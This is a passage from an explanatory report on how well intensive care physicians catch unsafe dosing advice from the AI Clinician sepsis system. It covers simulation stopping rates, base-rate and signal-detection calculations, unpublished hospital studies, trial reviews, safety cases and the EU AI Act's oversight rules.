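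There is fairly good evidence that AI errors cluster in this way. Sivaraman and colleagues examined cases in which their model rated very different treatments as plausible. In these cases, the advantage of the model's advice over the doctors' decisions was 4.83 points smaller than in all other cases, a statistically significant difference. Severity of illness alone had no such effect, as the advantage was about the same for patients with high organ-failure scores as for less severely ill patients.

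The evidence about physicians is weaker. Without advice, they chose an optimal treatment in fewer than half of the complex written cases, but the experiment included no simple cases for comparison. Choosing a suboptimal treatment also doesn't show that a physician would miss a dangerous one.

Clinicians may also be most willing to listen to an AI in these cases. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussed possible uses of AI in sepsis. They were sceptical about its advice on the first fluids and antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, but more receptive to advice on continuing fluids and choosing vasopressors. The researchers point out that five people can only illustrate the possibility.

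### Applying the miss rate to a different kind of error

The technical report applies a miss rate for extreme doses to the hazards defined in the 2022 study, although none of the simulation's unsafe recommendations met those definitions. The difference matters most for hazard A, in which a patient with very low blood pressure receives no vasopressor and almost no fluid. A doctor who would make that choice has no reason to stop an AI that recommends it. The Boston doctors made it in 54% of situations with very low blood pressure, and it accounts for roughly 70% of their hazardous choices.

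Physicians might therefore let more than half of such recommendations go ahead. Some of those decisions would be sound, since the 2022 definitions probably include many reasonable recommendations. If physicians missed half of the AI's hazardous recommendations, they would follow one in about 1% of decisions.

The AI Clinician's actual advice can be harder to judge than the doses planted in the simulations. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (2024), Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed a small group of doctors and nurses at three London hospitals. They showed some participants the record of a 45-year-old woman with sepsis and the system's recommendations for her.

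| Time | Mean arterial pressure | Vasopressor given | Vasopressor advised | Fluid given | Fluid advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 71 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 32 | 190 |
| 7 hours | 99 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 136 | 252 |
| 10 hours | 96 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 137 | 273 |

At 10 hours, there is a good case for reducing the vasopressor, because her blood pressure is well above the usual target of 65. At four hours, the system advises removing nearly all of the drug, although her pressure is only slightly above the target. That might be dangerous, or the extra fluid might offset the lost drug. A junior nurse partly agreed with the vasopressor advice but opposed the fluid, because the patient was passing little urine and could become overloaded. A yes-or-no question about stopping the AI would not capture that response.

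*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a newer kind of test, which checks whether clinicians can tell an AI's advice from a colleague's. The AI advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. The researchers plan to show 350 clinicians nine written cases, each with a treatment plan from either the AI or the patient's real clinicians, and ask them which it came from. If the clinicians can't tell, the researchers would take that as an early sign that the advice is safe and appropriate. But it would also mean that clinicians couldn't recognise the AI's mistakes by how strange they look, which is probably how many of the Imperial physicians recognised the unsafe doses.

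### How many stops would be needed

If *p* is the share of advice that is unsafe, *H* the stopping rate for unsafe advice (82% in the mock ward) and *F* the rate for safe advice (29%), the share of stops that hit unsafe advice is

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{stop})=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

In the simulation, a third of the advice was unsafe, so 62 of the 106 stops (58%) hit an unsafe dose. The share falls quickly as unsafe advice becomes rarer:

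| Advice that is unsafe | Advice that physicians stop | Stops that hit unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the simulation) | 46% | 58% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% |
| 2% (close to the retrained AI Clinician's rate on past records) | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 1.4% |

If 2% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would stop 163 of the 200 unsafe doses and about 2,840 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only about one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. Safer software would lower this proportion, because there would be fewer unsafe doses to stop and slightly more safe ones.

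Hospitals have already seen a similar problem with AI alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis, and it detected only a third of those who did. The Imperial team's registry entry, republished by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, cites earlier research in which clinicians frequently ignored AI alerts.

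Needless stops may have a different effect from false alerts, because a physician who refuses a dose believes the refusal is right. In sepsis, the physician will rarely find out if it was wrong, since nobody can show what the AI's dose would have done. They may conclude the tool is poor and stop consulting it, which would remove both its dangers and its benefits. Or colleagues may complain about the interruptions, and the physician may start letting doubtful doses run. None of the experiments on drug advice described here followed clinicians long enough to show which happens.

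### Vigilance when errors are rare

If physicians stop fewer doses because errors are rare, they will also catch fewer unsafe ones. With the sensitivity measured in the mock ward (a *d′* of about 1.45), they would catch 57% of unsafe doses if they stopped 10% of safe ones, 42% if they stopped 5%, and 19% if they stopped 1%.

Whether a physician should become more lenient depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In signal detection theory, a given threshold is the best choice for someone who considers a missed unsafe dose this many times as bad as a needless stop:

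$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a needless stop}}=\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-c\,d'}$$

Here *c* is the criterion, about −0.17 in the simulation. The ratio is about 2.6 when a third of the advice is unsafe and about 63 when 2% is. On a ward with 2% unsafe advice, the physicians' readiness to stop doses would therefore make sense only if they considered a miss some 60 times as bad as a needless stop. That seems reasonable for a twelvefold overdose of noradrenaline, but it may not be for a dose that is merely doubtful.

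Real people may also become less attentive without any such reasoning. In visual search studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The effect suggests that stopping rates would be lower on a ward, but it may not carry over fully, because a person searching an X-ray has to find something hidden, whereas a physician can already see the AI's dose and only has to question it.

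The experiments with planted errors can't settle this, because in those compared here, at least a fifth of the advice was wrong.

A mock ward is poorly suited to testing such a low rate, because with six patients per session a physician would need about eight sessions to see one unsafe dose. Written cases would be more practical, since doctors in the Imperial team's vignette study spent only about 80 seconds on each. One group of doctors could see their only unsafe recommendation near the end of 50 cases, while another group saw the same recommendation after many earlier errors. The 50 cases would take each doctor a little over an hour, but researchers would need many doctors because each one in the first group would provide only one useful answer.

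### What the mock ward leaves out

A real ward differs from the simulation in several other ways, and they don't all push the stopping rate in the same direction.

| Feature of a real ward | Probable effect on stopping unsafe doses | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy workload and time pressure | Lower | Weak and indirect |
| Repeated decisions | More chances to catch an error, but not independent ones | Reasoning only |
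| A patient who responds | Higher after the dose has started, mainly for vasopressors | Good on how the drug acts, none on stopping |
| Nurses who adjust doses to a target | Higher | A few interviews |
| Months of familiarity with the tool | Unclear | Weak and indirect |
| Nobody watching | Lower | Reasoning only |

A busy doctor would have less time than the physicians in the simulation to examine the patient and choose a dose before looking at the AI's, but there is little experimental evidence on whether this matters. Interruptions did not significantly affect the errors made by students in Lyell's study. Festor and colleagues estimated mental effort from the eye-tracking data, but these estimates did not correlate significantly with the difficulty of the cases.

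Help is harder to get at night, when fewer staff are available. A first-year doctor told Micocci and colleagues that on night shifts they would follow the AI only if its advice made sense and agreed with their own view, and even then they would prefer a colleague's opinion. Asking for help does little to protect a patient if no colleague is free to respond.

A doctor who misses an unsafe dose on a ward may notice it at the next review. If each review had an independent 82% chance of catching it, only about 3% of unsafe doses would get past two reviews. But the doctor may repeat the same misjudgement, and by the next review the AI's dose has become the patient's current dose. If the patient has been on an overdose for an hour, a further overdose could look normal on the chart.

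The patient's response can expose an error that everyone has missed. A large overdose of noradrenaline would usually raise the blood pressure within minutes and set off an alarm. The alarm may limit the harm, but it comes too late to prevent the dose. The signs can also be misleading. For the woman with leaking heart valves, a higher dose might raise her blood pressure to the usual target while more fluid collected in her lungs. Too much intravenous fluid is harder to notice quickly because its effects on the lungs and kidneys build up over hours.

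Nurses provide another check when they adjust the drugs to meet the doctor's target. Micocci and colleagues report that nurses adjust doses within a prescribed range and that only experienced nurses adjust vasopressors. A nurse who sees the blood pressure rise too far can reduce the dose before the doctor returns. All three nurses in the interviews questioned some part of the AI's advice. One could not understand why it recommended continuing a small dose of vasopressor after the patient had reached the target. The nurses' check would be much weaker if a hospital replaced the target with a fixed dose from the AI, as the simulation did.

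After hundreds of sensible recommendations, a physician may no longer check them and so miss an unsafe dose, but may also have learned which patients the tool handles badly. Over time, physicians who no longer choose doses themselves could lose the skill they need to judge the AI's. Sivaraman and colleagues warn of this loss, as do Micocci and colleagues, but neither group measured it.

The physicians in the mock ward also knew that researchers were recording their answers, and most people are more careful when someone is assessing them. But their mistakes could not hurt anyone, and doctors have a stronger reason to take care with a real patient, so the absence of an observer on a real ward may matter less than it seems.

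Physicians on a real ward would probably stop fewer unsafe doses at first sight than physicians in the simulation, but they and the nurses would correct some of the remaining ones later. Researchers can't yet quantify either effect.

### Two hospital studies with no published results

The Imperial team planned two studies of the AI Clinician with real patients that could have supplied some of these numbers. The team does not appear to have published results from either study.

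The first, XP1, used shadow mode. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records a favourable ethics opinion from January 2022. According to *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a registry entry republished by MedPath, senior intensive care doctors who were not treating the patients would choose doses before and after seeing the AI's, then rate the AI's dose as certainly too low, possibly too low, likely appropriate, possibly too high or certainly too high.

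XP1's listed outcomes don't include whether the doctors would stop the dose. But the share of doses they rated "certainly" too high or too low would help estimate how often the system gives unsafe advice to current British patients. The 2% figure is so far based on old American records.

XP2 was to run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. The study's entry, reproduced in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, includes almost the same stop question as the simulation. Doctors would say whether they would intervene if the AI's dose "was to be administered automatically", and whether they would change their own prescription because of the advice. The team described the study as preparation for a large randomised clinical trial.

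Both registry entries are out of date. Syfrah lists XP1's status as unknown, with a target of 15 participants, a planned end in August 2024 and a last update in October 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* gives the same status for XP2, with a target of 64 participants, a planned end in June 2023 and a last update in February 2023. The registry uses "unknown" when a study has passed its planned end and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. XP2's entry refers to XP1 in the past tense, so at least some of XP1 seems to have taken place, but the public record does not show whether XP2 ever started.

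XP2 would have been a useful test even without planted errors. If 2% of the advice were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the mock ward, we would expect them to say they would stop about 30% of all doses. A much lower figure would suggest that they were less willing to refuse advice on a real ward, or that more of the doses were close to what they would have chosen themselves. But the study could not have measured the stopping rate for unsafe advice precisely. Researchers need about 57 unsafe doses to estimate a rate of about 82% to within 10 percentage points. If only 2% of doses were unsafe, they would need more than 2,800 recommendations to get that many, and a panel would still have to decide which ones were unsafe.

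### What clinical trials have measured

Other decision support systems have reached randomised clinical trials in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten of these trials, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five other computerised decision support.

In eight of the clinical trials, the system improved at least one aspect of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol. Most of the clinical trials found no consistent effect on patients' outcomes, and only two found lower mortality. One of those two tested a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system, so both systems flagged patients who needed attention and left the choice of treatment to staff.

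Clinical trials are much better evidence than simulations of whether decision support helps patients, but they don't replace a stopping rate. A trial measures the combined effect of good advice, bad advice and how staff respond to both. If a system helped many patients slightly and occasionally harmed one badly, the average might still look good. Munoz and colleagues also found that researchers often reported the interaction between staff and AI incompletely, so it is hard to tell whether a system failed to help because its advice was poor or because staff ignored good advice.

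*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis warning system, in which Adams and colleagues followed more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the patients may have differed in other ways, and the gap is not a reliable estimate of the system's benefit. But a clinical trial that only compared hospitals with and without the system could not have examined whether clinicians' responses mattered.

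Dosing systems have not progressed as far. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* argues that researchers must test such models on new patients, with safety-focused outcomes, before anyone uses them to guide treatment of low blood pressure. It recommends treating most of their output as a source of hypotheses until then.

### Using the simulation in a safety case

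Developers of high-risk systems often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The 2022 hazard study used Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS requires developers to state their claims and supporting evidence at every stage of a model's development, from defining its role and hazards to its data, training, testing and deployment.

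In their University of York blog post, the researchers place the simulation in the deployment stage, which concerns how the model works within a larger system that includes its users. The 2022 study belongs mostly to the earlier stages.

In a safety case, the simulation can support the claim that intensive care physicians stop most extreme doses when they have examined the patient, chosen a dose of their own and been asked directly about stopping the AI's. This is useful evidence that past records could not have supplied. The simulation can also reveal problems, such as confusing explanations or a hard-to-use screen, early enough to fix them. But to claim that physicians will catch 82% of all unsafe advice on a busy ward, a developer would need further evidence on each difference between the simulation and the ward. The developer could also rely less on physicians, for instance by having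 the software block extreme doses before anyone sees them. Physicians would then mainly have to catch less obvious errors, for which the simulation did not measure a stopping rate.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard their output and interrupt them. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A dosing system sold in the EU would almost certainly be high-risk, because it would be a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

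These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The Act does not govern the use of a tool in London, but a British developer would have to comply to sell it in the EU.

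The oversight rule sets no minimum stopping rate. A stop button and a training course may satisfy much of its wording, but they don't show that physicians will press the button at the right moment. Simulations with planted errors are one of the few ways to check this before a system reaches patients. To support a claim that oversight is effective, the simulations would have to include the staff who will use the tool, the screen they will see and errors the real software is likely to make.

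Passing such a test would not settle who should be blamed for errors physicians miss. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual model of AI support risks reducing the clinician to a "sense check" who remains legally accountable for decisions made with the AI. If 2% of the AI's advice is unsafe, the clinician has to find one unsafe dose in every 50, and at the simulated rates would miss nearly one in five of the unsafe doses.
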